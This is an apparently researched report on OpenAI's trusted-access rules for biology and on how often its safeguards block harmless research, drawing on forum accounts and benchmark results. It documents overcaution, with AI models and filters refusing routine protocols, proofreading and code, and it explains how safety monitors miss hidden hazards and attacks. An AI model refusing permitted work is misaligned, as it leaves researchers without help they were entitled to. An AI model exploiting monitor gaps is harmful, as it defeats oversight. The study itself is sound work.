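- **Insider-risk controls.** OpenAI's examples are periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties for people with special privileges. Separation of duties means, for instance, that the administrator who adds users is not the only person who checks the list.
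- **A named lead.** Somebody must be responsible for monitoring and responding to insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme. Without a name, each department could assume that another was watching.

The customer ticks the statements that apply to it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would reject an organisation that left one unticked or ask it to fix the gap.

A customer that suspects unauthorised access or misuse must notify OpenAI within 24 hours. The same deadline applies to any violation of the terms. The 24 hours begin at suspicion, so the customer cannot wait to finish an internal investigation. Early notice lets OpenAI close the account while the customer is still working out what happened, which gives an attacker less time to use a stolen password. The rule is demanding for a small laboratory, though, where the only person who knows the contract may be away for the weekend.

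The indemnity is the term most likely to worry a lawyer. If somebody uses the customer's access credentials in violation of the terms and a third party wins money from OpenAI as a result, the customer must cover the cost, including reasonable legal fees. This could apply even if a thief used a stolen login, because the wording is not limited to the customer's own staff. The indemnity also overrides any conflicting term in the main agreement, which could include a cap on liability. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept such a term. The clause protects OpenAI's finances and gives customers a strong reason to guard their accounts.

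OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, if it considers this necessary to protect its services or business. It can also demand new assurances or add conditions. These powers let OpenAI act on an early warning, before it can prove that anyone broke a rule. But a project that depends on the model could suddenly lose access, and the contract gives the customer no right to a hearing.

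OpenAI may change the terms by posting a new version on the form's web page. A customer that keeps using the programme after that accepts the changes, which are not retroactive. It is therefore a good idea for the named lead to check the page periodically.

### A drug company and a PhD student apply

Suppose a drug company with 400 employees wants help with an antiviral project, and a PhD student who pays for a personal ChatGPT account is working on the same virus. Both are honest, and both try to apply through the form for mainline models.

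| Requirement | Drug company | PhD student |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity and affiliation | The research director can prove both | The student can prove both |
| Authority to apply for the organisation | The company authorises the director | **Fails:** the university has not authorised the student |
| Research that fits the institution's mission | Antiviral research is the company's business | The project fits the university's mission, but the university is not applying |
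| Misconduct channels and insider-risk controls | The compliance department already runs them | **Fails:** the university may have them, but the student cannot vouch for them |
| A named lead for insider threats | The head of security takes the role | **Fails:** nobody has agreed to do it |
| Indemnity | The company's lawyers accept it, perhaps reluctantly | **Fails:** the student cannot bind the university |

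The drug company has little to do except describe its project well. If it later wants GPT-Rosalind, the director goes through the ID and business checks, an account owner accepts the terms and prices, and an administrator enables the model for the project team. A company of this size would probably have most of the controls OpenAI requires anyway, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets.

The student's first problem is lacking the authority to sign. Someone with a personal account can start the form, but the contract is between OpenAI and an "entity", so the student would be signing for a university that has not agreed to it. Falsely claiming authority would also breach the accuracy warranty.

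Applying as a one-person organisation would not help either. Separation of duties needs at least two people, and an anonymous reporting line is useless when the only person who could report misconduct is the one committing it. OpenAI publishes no minimum size, so a consultant who had set up a company might get further than the student. But the conditions depend on colleagues watching each other, which can't happen when someone works alone.

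GPT-Rosalind is no easier to get. Buying a subscription does not provide access, and an institution needs an Enterprise or Business agreement before it can apply. The student's best chance is to persuade the head of the lab to apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, or to persuade the university itself to apply. Some universities have already arranged access. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would give researchers GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace, with setup instructions and guidance on responsible use, so a student there might only need to join that workspace.

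Researchers outside the United States can get help only from their university. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan described being stuck at this point.

Individual researchers can apply to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* if they have published research in an eligible field, such as biology or chemistry, within the past three years. The programme gives them free ordinary subscriptions, but OpenAI offers no way for scientists to use their publications to get fuller answers about biology.

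The notice that blocked users receive could easily mislead the student. According to a user who quoted it in the forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, it ends with "Eligible researchers can apply for Trusted Access", but under the rules the eligible party is the researcher's organisation.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a university can investigate a complaint, dismiss a student or pay a claim. OpenAI has far less to rely on if it approves someone who has only proved their identity. But the student fails for reasons unrelated to competence or intent, and may know more about the virus than anyone at the drug company. The student could qualify with the same project if a supervisor signed.

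### What OpenAI has not disclosed about its vetting

It is hard to judge from the forms how strict the vetting is. OpenAI has not published approval rates, so it could be rejecting most applicants or almost none under the same criteria. It also has not said how long decisions take. It reviews biodefence proposals on a rolling basis and lets institutions follow their GPT-Rosalind applications online, but it gives no deadline for either decision. A student with a year of funding left may not be able to plan around an unknown wait.

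OpenAI also does not say who reviews applications or what qualifications they have, though it mentions that specialists review potentially high-risk activity by existing customers. Reviewers' qualifications matter most when the science is unusual. A reviewer trained in virology could probably tell a sensible vaccine project from a suspicious one, but one trained in corporate compliance might notice only that both mention a dangerous virus.

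OpenAI describes no formal appeal to anyone who wasn't involved in the original decision. It tells unsuccessful GPT-Rosalind applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice and to contact its support staff if the next step is unclear. It warns that applying again does not guarantee approval. Biodefence applicants may submit a revised proposal, but OpenAI does not give detailed feedback on rejected proposals, so applicants may have to guess what to revise.

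OpenAI can request documents at any time during the access period, but it has not disclosed how often it does so, or whether it ever visits customers or hires outside auditors. Much of the governance evidence seems to consist of the applicant's own statements. An organisation could truthfully report having a misconduct line even if no employee had ever heard of it. The accuracy warranty would help OpenAI only after it had discovered a lie by other means.

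### How pathogen laboratories and DNA suppliers do it

Two older systems in biology address a similar problem. The first controls access to select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers severe threats to health or agriculture, such as Ebola virus. Under Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers the agents that threaten people, a laboratory must register with the government and name a responsible official. These requirements resemble OpenAI's approach, and a person needs a registered organisation to work with the agents.

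But the FBI also conducts a security risk assessment of each person who will have access, looking for legal bars such as certain criminal convictions. An approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are suitable and keep monitoring them. Federal inspectors can visit without notice. A laboratory that loses its registration, or a person who is denied access, can appeal in writing. OpenAI asks its customers for some of the same internal controls, but has no equivalent of the FBI's records and has announced no inspections or formal appeals.

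Companies that sell synthetic DNA work under lighter rules. In guidance from October 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that they verify their customers' identities and screen the sequences they order. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the company should establish that the customer has a legitimate use for it before shipping. Much of the scrutiny therefore depends on the order, so even a well-known institute should expect questions if it orders part of a dangerous virus, while a student who wants a harmless gene may face only a basic identity check.

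A DNA supplier can also ask a customer with no institutional affiliation those questions before deciding whether to ship. OpenAI has no comparable step for the PhD student. If its monitors block a question about a failing virus culture, the student can report the block as a mistake but cannot submit evidence of who they are or what the answer is for.

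## What have researchers reported being blocked from doing?

Researchers have reported that OpenAI's products refused to help with laboratory protocols, code, summaries of papers, questions about how cells behave, and even proofreading. Most of these accounts are anonymous posts on OpenAI's own forum, and they often don't quote the request that failed. They are good evidence that the safeguards sometimes stop ordinary work, and of how that feels, but they can't show how often it happens, because people who get a normal answer rarely post about it. One person who does molecular biology in a home laboratory and regularly asks AI models about bench work and growing bacteria could remember only one such problem with ChatGPT.

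Hardly any biologists seem to have complained publicly about ChatGPT agent. NTI's *Risky Business* asked how the protections would perform in the months after the agent's launch, but reported no blocked users. The complaints began with GPT-5, which reached far more people.

### Laboratory protocols in 2025

In *Terms of use and Usage policies for scientific protocols*, a forum thread from about August 2025, a researcher described asking ChatGPT for a sequencing protocol that would recover as much endogenous DNA (the sample's own DNA, not contamination) as possible. The researcher listed the laboratory's equipment, including two sequencing machines and an enzyme for copying DNA. ChatGPT withheld the answer with the notice "We've limited access to this content for safety reasons." The researcher got the same notice after removing the aim and asking only for the best protocol for the same equipment,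 which suggests that the mention of endogenous DNA had not triggered the block.

It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. Reading the DNA in a sample does not involve growing or modifying a self-replicating agent, so it seems to fall outside OpenAI's high-risk category. But a sequencing protocol is a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, which OpenAI treats cautiously. The researcher could not tell from the notice which rule applied.

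Others in the thread had the same trouble, and one called the model impossible to use for "99% of what I need". Another could get answers only by switching from the thinking model to the standard one. Switching would probably help much less now that ChatGPT's everyday models are also at the High level.

In *GPT-5 Coding Feels Downgraded*, a thread mostly about programming, a user reported that GPT-5 had declined for safety reasons to say how fast to run a centrifuge to separate human cells. The user pointed out that the information is public and said the older GPT-4o worked well. If the account is accurate, this block is much harder to defend than the one on the sequencing protocol, because separating human cells is routine and involves no pathogen. But the user paraphrased both the question and the reply, so nobody else can check what was said.

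### Code, manuscripts and cell biology in 2026

By July 2026, complaints covered computing as well as bench work. A user wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode had become much less useful since GPT-5.6. The user said they often stopped during debugging, paper searches, summaries of results and discussions of an analysis. The notice began "This content can't be shown", followed by an explanation that OpenAI was especially careful with biological research that could pose safety risks.

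OpenAI's policy does not treat computational biology as automatically safe, so some of these blocks may have been intentional. Summarising results would not usually seem to need blocking, but the user did not give a specific example. Both people who replied recommended the application form for Trusted Access for Biology Research.

*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* reports that the safeguards blocked the researcher with the sequencing machines again in August. With an important deadline coming, they had left Codex working overnight on a research task. It stopped without warning, and a notice much like the one from July appeared. The researcher asked it to show whatever part of the response was allowed, and received the same notice. They said they were seriously considering cancelling a subscription they had held for about three years.

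When Codex is working unattended, a block can waste the whole night because nobody is there to rephrase the request. In an ordinary chat, a biologist might lose only a minute. The researcher never said what the task was, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's system blocked it by mistake or correctly enforced its policy.

Several other scientists added their own cases to the thread:

- A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells infected with an enterovirus changes as the virus replicates. ChatGPT refused to show an answer.
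- A diabetes researcher complained that GPT-6 Astra paused for "a little extra thought" on every turn of a conversation and occasionally censored completely harmless requests. This researcher planned to go back to Claude, Anthropic's model, once their patience ran out.
- An author with a finished manuscript wanted ChatGPT to tidy the text and check the spelling, but kept getting the safety messages.
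- A PhD student in the United States with five years of research in immunology said the restrictions limited about half of their work. The student pays for one of OpenAI's most expensive personal plans, with money from the department, and considers the model better than its competitors at understanding instructions.

The virologist's case is the most useful of these because it includes the blocked question. The virologist asked for an explanation of what happens inside an infected cell, which looks like low-risk dual use that OpenAI's policy allows. The virologist believed the software had simply reacted to the words "virus" and "replication".

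### Similar complaints about other companies

Some researchers have been restricted by several companies' models. A researcher in Nigeria was responding to a federal government call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for guidance on designing a vaccine by computer from the genomes of Lassa strains circulating in the country. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek gave substantially more, and the researcher used it to design vaccine fragments that are now ready for laboratory evaluation.

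This researcher supports biological safeguards but doubts that they reduce the risk if they only send people to another system. The doubt is reasonable, but the account does not include the exact questions, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT withheld working detail, as its policy requires, or a general explanation that anyone should be able to get. Lassa virus is a select agent in the United States, so a strict response is less surprising here than it was for the centrifuge.

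In May 2026, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware, said of using the most advanced AI models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". He was quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which introduces a test of how often AI models refuse harmless biology requests. Boyle was speaking about advanced models in general and gave no example involving OpenAI. He knows the subject but is not a neutral source, because he helped create the test and co-wrote the paper about it, *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026).

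The best-documented complaint is about Claude. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick published their full prompt and results in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They asked how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA, which makes the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four models with openly downloadable weights answered.

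Quick, an expert molecular biologist, graded the answers. Opus 5 got 75%, and the best answers from two of the open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This was one question with one grader, so it is weak evidence about which model is best, but it shows that a strict filter can block a medical question that other models answer well. Constantinides also found that, in the same week, one version of Claude refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

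### Five kinds of complaint

The accounts cover several problems that would need different remedies. For example, a more accurate monitor would help the virologist who asked about acidity, but not someone whose request the policy is meant to restrict.

| Complaint | Example | Probable cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic match | Acidity in infected cells | The monitor mistakes an explanation for high-risk help | A more accurate monitor |
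| Protocol detail withheld by design | Perhaps the sequencing protocol or the Lassa vaccine | OpenAI restricts practical detail for the public | Trusted access, or a narrower policy |
| Delay from extra checks | Astra pausing on every turn | OpenAI checks the account's messages more closely | A faster check, or fewer accounts under it |
| No way to appeal | The virologist's exchange with the help bot | Automated support sends users back to the application rules | A person who can review evidence |
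| No eligible institution | The US PhD student | OpenAI approves organisations | A route for individuals |

LatchBio's work gives some support to the virologist's suspicion about keywords. LatchBio argues that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. Part of its evidence is that the models that refused harmless tasks more often also refused disguised dangerous tasks more often. That could be because both kinds of task contain technical words that set off a filter, but it could also be because some companies are stricter about everything.

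OpenAI's system is more elaborate than a list of forbidden words, and the reasoning monitor also checks the model's answer, which a blocked user never sees. If ChatGPT had started to explain how to measure acidity in infected cells, the monitor might have flagged that answer rather than the question. It could likewise have flagged ChatGPT's corrected version of the manuscript, since a corrected methods section is a detailed protocol even if the person asking for corrections wrote it.

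In most of the setups LatchBio tested, the provider's filter stopped more requests than the model refused. This may explain why so many users describe the same notice. A model can explain its refusal and still answer the part it classifies as safe, whereas a filter replaces the answer with standard text. When the Codex user asked for the permitted part, they got the notice again.

An early version of OpenAI's help page on safety checks, from about the time of GPT-5.6's release, probably explains the diabetes researcher's delays. According to that version, if an account had recently sent many requests that looked risky, extra checks could run for a while on every message to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including messages unrelated to biology. Activity in Codex could slow down ChatGPT for the same user. New requests that looked risky could extend the period, and OpenAI gave no fixed length for it.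 Astra presumably works in a similar way. If so, a biologist who asks about biology all day could keep renewing the checks without knowing it, especially since OpenAI cut these details when it shortened the page in late July.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI acknowledges on the help page for its Special Access Program that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial, and says it takes a conservative, safety-first approach in dual-use cases.

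The press has paid more attention to the opposite failure, in which the models answer requests they should refuse. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some users had received step-by-step guides. It also reported that OpenAI executives had told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If that is right, the company's leaders knew that refusals could block scientists and wanted to limit this, even while employees were finding answers that revealed too much.

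OpenAI's advice to narrow a blocked request and leave out unnecessary procedural detail does little to help the people in these threads. The question about acidity was already narrow and contained no procedure. The person with the manuscript cannot leave out the methods and still have them proofread. Someone who leaves Codex running overnight might avoid a block by planning the task more carefully, but they would have to guess which step would be blocked.

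OpenAI warned in the earlier version of its help page that marking a mistaken block with a thumbs-down does not immediately lift extra checks on an account. Users who write to support can include the request ID, if there is one, so that staff can find the exact event.

The virologist in Taiwan tried the help centre but reached only a bot, and wrote that there were "no real persons" there to help. The bot kept returning to setting up a workspace and applying for trusted access, neither of which was possible without an institutional account. Support may have worked better for other users, since people whose problems are solved have less reason to complain on a forum.

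### Unequal access between countries and institutions

The virologist's university has no budget for an OpenAI contract, so researchers there pay for their own accounts and have nobody who can apply for vetted access on their behalf. The virologist accused OpenAI of "cutting the lifeline" for such researchers.

The researcher who lost the night's work in August said that computers, specialist software and laboratory supplies are already harder to get in Brazil and some other countries. Tools such as Codex and GPT-Rosalind could reduce that disadvantage, but tight restrictions on biology could add to it. The researcher in Nigeria had a similar concern about people who study diseases common in poorer countries, because their work is more likely to involve a dangerous local pathogen and their institutions may be less able to arrange special access.

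Money and paperwork can also be obstacles in richer countries. In another post in the August thread, a user complained that small university laboratories often cannot get an Enterprise account for administrative or financial reasons, and that biology was "being monopolized". The user claimed that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences, but gave no figures. The US PhD student's laboratory uses both team and individual subscriptions because its members like different tools for different tasks. The Rosalind Academic Plan may now help such a laboratory, but only with GPT-Rosalind.

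The PhD student, who had already given OpenAI an ID, proposed a yearly check of individual researchers instead. It could combine a background check, a questionnaire, proof of work in biology such as transcripts or grant numbers, and an automatic search for the person's publications. This would not replace the institutional oversight that OpenAI relies on. The student also conceded that background checks would be easy mainly for US citizens.

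The virologist suggested evidence that researchers in most countries could supply: a university web page, an institutional ID and an email address. OpenAI could check these fairly easily, but they would show only that someone works at a university, not that the university knows what the person is asking the model to do.

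## How often do the safeguards stop harmless biology?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its safeguards stop harmless biology requests in ordinary use. Rates in published tests of its recent models range from about 1%, for short, mostly conceptual questions, to 44%, for long research tasks that often mention toxins or pathogens. The testers also disagree about which requests count as harmless.

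### OpenAI's 2025 accuracy figures

In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported the recall and precision of its two monitors in July 2025. Recall is the share of relevant items that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Recall | Precision | Test material |
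|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Any biology | 0.960 | 0.737 | A sample resembling everyday traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use help | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately difficult biology |

About a quarter of the text that the topical classifier flagged was not biology, but these mistakes have little effect on users because a flag at this stage only sends the text to the reasoning monitor for a closer look. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology.

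The reasoning monitor's mistakes matter more because it can block an answer. About 35% of its flags in the test were wrong, and it missed about 16% of the hazardous items. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including attacks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example.

OpenAI had deliberately favoured recall over precision. There is a good argument for that choice, since a harmful answer the monitor misses could help someone build a weapon, while a mistaken block usually just delays a scientist. But OpenAI wrote in its GPT-6 Astra card that it worries less about a single response getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need tailored help many times. That seems to leave room for a somewhat less strict monitor, although one that missed more on each attempt would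 also let a patient attacker collect more.

These figures measure how well the monitor follows OpenAI's policy, which also restricts some vaccine work. Stopping a vaccine researcher from seeing a corrected protocol therefore counts as a success in the test, and even a monitor with perfect precision would leave the researcher without an answer.

OpenAI also had some evidence from sixteen testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who tried to get dangerous material out of a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. In 25 of their 179 submissions to OpenAI (14%), they reported that the model had been needlessly cautious in a safe conversation about biology. This percentage isn't a rate of over-refusal, because the testers were mainly looking for dangerous answers and chose which conversations to send. OpenAI did not say how many harmless questions the testers had asked.

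### From the test set to everyday traffic

Calculating the chance that the monitor stops a harmless question requires its recall, its precision, and the hazardous share of the test set. OpenAI did not publish that share, so suppose, as an illustration, that the test set had 1,000 items and 20% of them were hazardous.

1. There would be 200 hazardous items and 800 harmless ones.
2. With a recall of 0.838, the monitor would flag about 168 of the hazardous items.
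3. With a precision of 0.647, those 168 would make up 64.7% of all flags. The monitor would therefore have flagged about 259 items, including 91 harmless ones.
4. It would have wrongly flagged 91 of the 800 harmless items, or about 11%.

Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of hazardous requests than the test did, so a larger share of the monitor's flags would be wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 biology messages are hazardous and that the monitor performs exactly as it did in the test. It would catch 84 of the 100 hazardous messages, but it would also flag about 1,130 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct, because harmless messages would greatly outnumber hazardous ones.

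Both assumptions are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the first one.

| Assumed hazardous share of the test set | Harmless test items wrongly flagged | Correct flags if 1% of traffic is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |

The monitor probably makes fewer mistakes in ordinary use than any of these rows indicate, because everyday questions are easier to classify than the test questions. Most people who ask ChatGPT about biology presumably want to know things like how a vaccine works or what an enzyme does, and the monitor should rarely mistake such questions for weapons work.

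If the monitor instead wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless messages and still caught 84 of the 100 hazardous ones, it would produce 84 correct flags and 99 mistaken ones, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong. At the same detection and error rates, if only one message in 1,000 were hazardous, about 8% of the flags would be correct.

So OpenAI could truthfully say that its monitor almost never stops harmless biology, and a blocked scientist could still be right to suspect a mistake. The mistakes would fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles the borderline cases in the test, such as virologists.

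### OpenAI's figures for its 2026 models

OpenAI tested its monitoring system again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The test set included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic cases of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in practice. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Like the 2025 test set, this one consists of difficult cases, so it has the same limits as a guide to everyday use.

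OpenAI's biology scores for the models without the monitors are more useful here. The prompts came from synthetic data, testers' attacks and real traffic.

| Model | Harmless requests over-refused | Dual-use requests handled safely | Severe requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 97.0% | 99.8% |

Astra is much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but it refuses harmless requests twice as often, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day, describes Astra as better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That claim covers all subjects combined. In biology, Astra improved on GPT-5.5 but not on Sol, so the general claim would mislead biologists.

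OpenAI uses its own prompts and its own definition of a harmless request, so its results are hard to compare with other companies'. *RefusalBench* (2026), which introduces another test of refusals in biology, notes that AI companies now compete to claim fewer false refusals, but argues that these claims rest on "no shared evidence base" for scientific tasks.

OpenAI's capability tests contain another clue. It reports Astra's ordinary score on each test and a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that caution does not hide what the model knows. The gap between the scores is roughly the share of questions that Astra refused or answered too vaguely:

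- about 4% of 108 questions about errors in commonly published laboratory protocols
- about 7% of 322 virology troubleshooting questions
- about 15% of 156 questions based on scientists' own unpublished protocols
- about 27% of 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed at each stage of creating a biological threat

OpenAI presumably wants Astra to refuse many of the threat questions. The 4% is the most worrying figure for an ordinary laboratory, because those protocols are already public. The 15% is harder to judge because the protocols come from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, so the refused questions could include both sensitive virus work and routine procedures. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests.

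### BioTIER

The broadest independent measurement comes from BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent catastrophic biological harm. It tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it answers harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*).

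| Set | Prompts | Examples of subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading DNA screening; making a pathogen escape immunity | Nobody, apart from a few specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | General virus engineering; growing a virus through repeated rounds of cell culture | Verified researchers, but not the public |
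| Related Biology | 144 | Telling vaccine antibodies from those left by an infection; ordinary molecular biology | Everyone |

The middle row in effect specifies what trusted access should do. SecureBio wants models to give these 149 answers to scientists whose institutions oversee them and to refuse the same questions from anyone else. In one of the prompts, a researcher whose virus is growing less well after many rounds of culture asks for help improving the protocol. This is very close to the virologist's question about a failing culture, so if ChatGPT refused that virologist, the refusal would count as correct under BioTIER.

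SecureBio calls 60 of the 144 harmless prompts close to the boundary. These concern subjects such as virology, biosafety or the history of biological weapons, but ask only for general or widely known information. The other 84 cover more ordinary biology, including immunology, biochemistry and stem cells. At least some of the harmless prompts are real troubleshooting questions, such as one that asks why an experiment to isolate DNA attached to a particular protein recovered none.

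SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026, putting each prompt to each model ten times. A request counted as refused if the provider's filter stopped it. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained the specific information requested, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time. Responses that offered only general or related information also counted as refusals, which matters for OpenAI because its safe completions often take that form.

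Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%), whose mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a minority of models over-refuse legitimate science. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later run of 13 models in which the lowest scorer, Beam itself, responded properly to 97.2% of the harmless prompts.

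OpenAI's models did well on harmless questions and moderately well on dangerous ones. The table combines Marshall and colleagues' results with SecureBio's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The refusals column covers both restricted sets together.

| Model | Restricted prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 76.1% | Between 95.3% and 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | About 98% or more |
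| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-5.5, in May | 67.2% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-5.5, in July | 52.3% | Within about 2 points of May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The two rows for GPT-5.5 come from tests seven weeks apart. Marshall and colleagues used identical prompts and grading both times, but the model's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points. SecureBio takes shifts like this as evidence that companies adjust their safeguards after release. A scientist who found GPT-5.5 too strict in May might therefore have found it less strict in July, without any announcement of a new model.

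Astra, by contrast, refused many more of the restricted prompts than Sol but also stopped more of the harmless ones, 4.7% compared with 1%. That is a difference of about five prompts out of 144, which would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with OpenAI's own finding that Astra over-refuses more in biology than Sol did.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to accept these refusals of harmless prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of restricted prompts in May and 73.5% in July, while its refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, apparently because Google began to filter requests outside the model. But Gemini still refused fewer restricted prompts than Astra does, and the last improvements may be the hardest to make without also blocking harmless questions that are close to restricted ones.

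SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the best models on BioTIER refuse more than 90% of dangerous prompts. By that standard OpenAI's models are fairly permissive, whereas complaints from blocked users on OpenAI's forum suggest they are strict. Both could be accurate, because SecureBio's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones, and a working biologist is more likely to paste in a protocol and ask about a detail. The researchers also found that recent OpenAI models tend to refuse practical requests rather than conceptual ones, so working scientists would complain more often than a test with many conceptual questions suggests.

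BioTIER also tests only one message at a time, in English and without tools, so it does not cover long conversations or unattended overnight work in Codex. It does not check whether answers are correct. Several AI companies helped fund SecureBio's development of the benchmark, although SecureBio says no funder had any role in the prompts or the analysis.

### BioSecBench-Refusal

LatchBio's benchmark produced much less favourable results. LatchBio sells biology software, so it has a commercial interest in models that refuse less, and it built the test with American Wetware, where Patrick Boyle works. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks written by 14 specialists, most with data files that the model has to open and analyse.

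The 61 Routine tasks are based on published research. In one, the model receives the structure of a cobra toxin and has to design small proteins that bind to it, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46, the Red-Team tasks, look like ordinary research but contain a hidden hazard. In one of these, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

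The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model read files, run code and work through several steps. They ran every task three times with each combination. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Claude Opus models refused the most in both sets.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to complete 44% of the Routine tasks because of refusals. OpenAI's filters blocked 40%, and the model declined another 4%. The researchers identified filter blocks by the phrase "limited access to this content for safety reasons", which also appeared in the notice that forum users quoted in 2025. They counted runs with no usable record as not blocked, so the true figure could be slightly higher.

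This result supports the users who complained about Codex, but 44% is not the rate at which OpenAI stops harmless biology. Wintermute and colleagues chose tasks with words likely to set off a filter, and they write that the Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". Some could involve practical work that OpenAI's policy restricts for the public, in which case the filter worked as intended. The researchers argue that a refusal is stricter than the peer-reviewed journals that published the work. That comparison is reasonable for judging how much refusals hinder science, but a model can also adapt a method to the user's materials and answer follow-up questions, which a journal article cannot.

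For nearly every combination, the refusal rate was higher on Routine tasks than on Red-Team tasks. The design of the test partly explains this. The Red-Team tasks were written to avoid suspicious words, and their danger was in the data, where a filter that reads only the text will miss it. The gap also grew with the biosafety level of the work, from level 1 (organisms that do not usually cause disease) to level 3 (pathogens that can cause serious disease through the air). Scientists in high-containment laboratories could therefore expect more interruptions than colleagues who work with harmless bacteria.

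In another version of the test, the researchers asked each model to judge whether a task raised a biosecurity concern, rather than carry it out. OpenAI's filter still stopped 40% of the Routine tasks before GPT-5.5 could judge them. The model rejected another 20% of all Routine tasks, compared with the 4% it had declined when asked to do the work.

GPT-5.5 may have become more cautious because the question raised the possibility of danger. The researchers hope that models given room to reason will catch hazards that filters miss, and they found some early signs of this. When asked to judge the tasks, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% in the ordinary version. But a model that rejects a third of legitimate tasks would not help scientists much.

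### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts but was stopped on 44% of LatchBio's Routine tasks. Since the model is the same, most of the difference must come from the tests themselves or from changes OpenAI made to its filters between the two tests.

This is partly due to the choice of material. SecureBio classified much of practical virology as material the public should not receive, while LatchBio treated similar published work as legitimate research. Refusing to help with the failing virus culture would improve a model's score on BioTIER but could make it look over-cautious on LatchBio's test.

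Long tasks also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If a safeguard wrongly stopped 2% of harmless steps, about a third of 20-step projects would be blocked at least once. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely, because a topic that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again. Still, a safeguard that seems accurate in a single exchange could be a serious nuisance in Codex.

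For most biologists, the rate at which the safeguards stop harmless work is probably between the two results. A student's occasional questions are closer to BioTIER's harmless set, while a computational virologist who gives Codex a folder of viral genomes is doing work closer to LatchBio's tasks.

### Refusals on laboratory-knowledge tests

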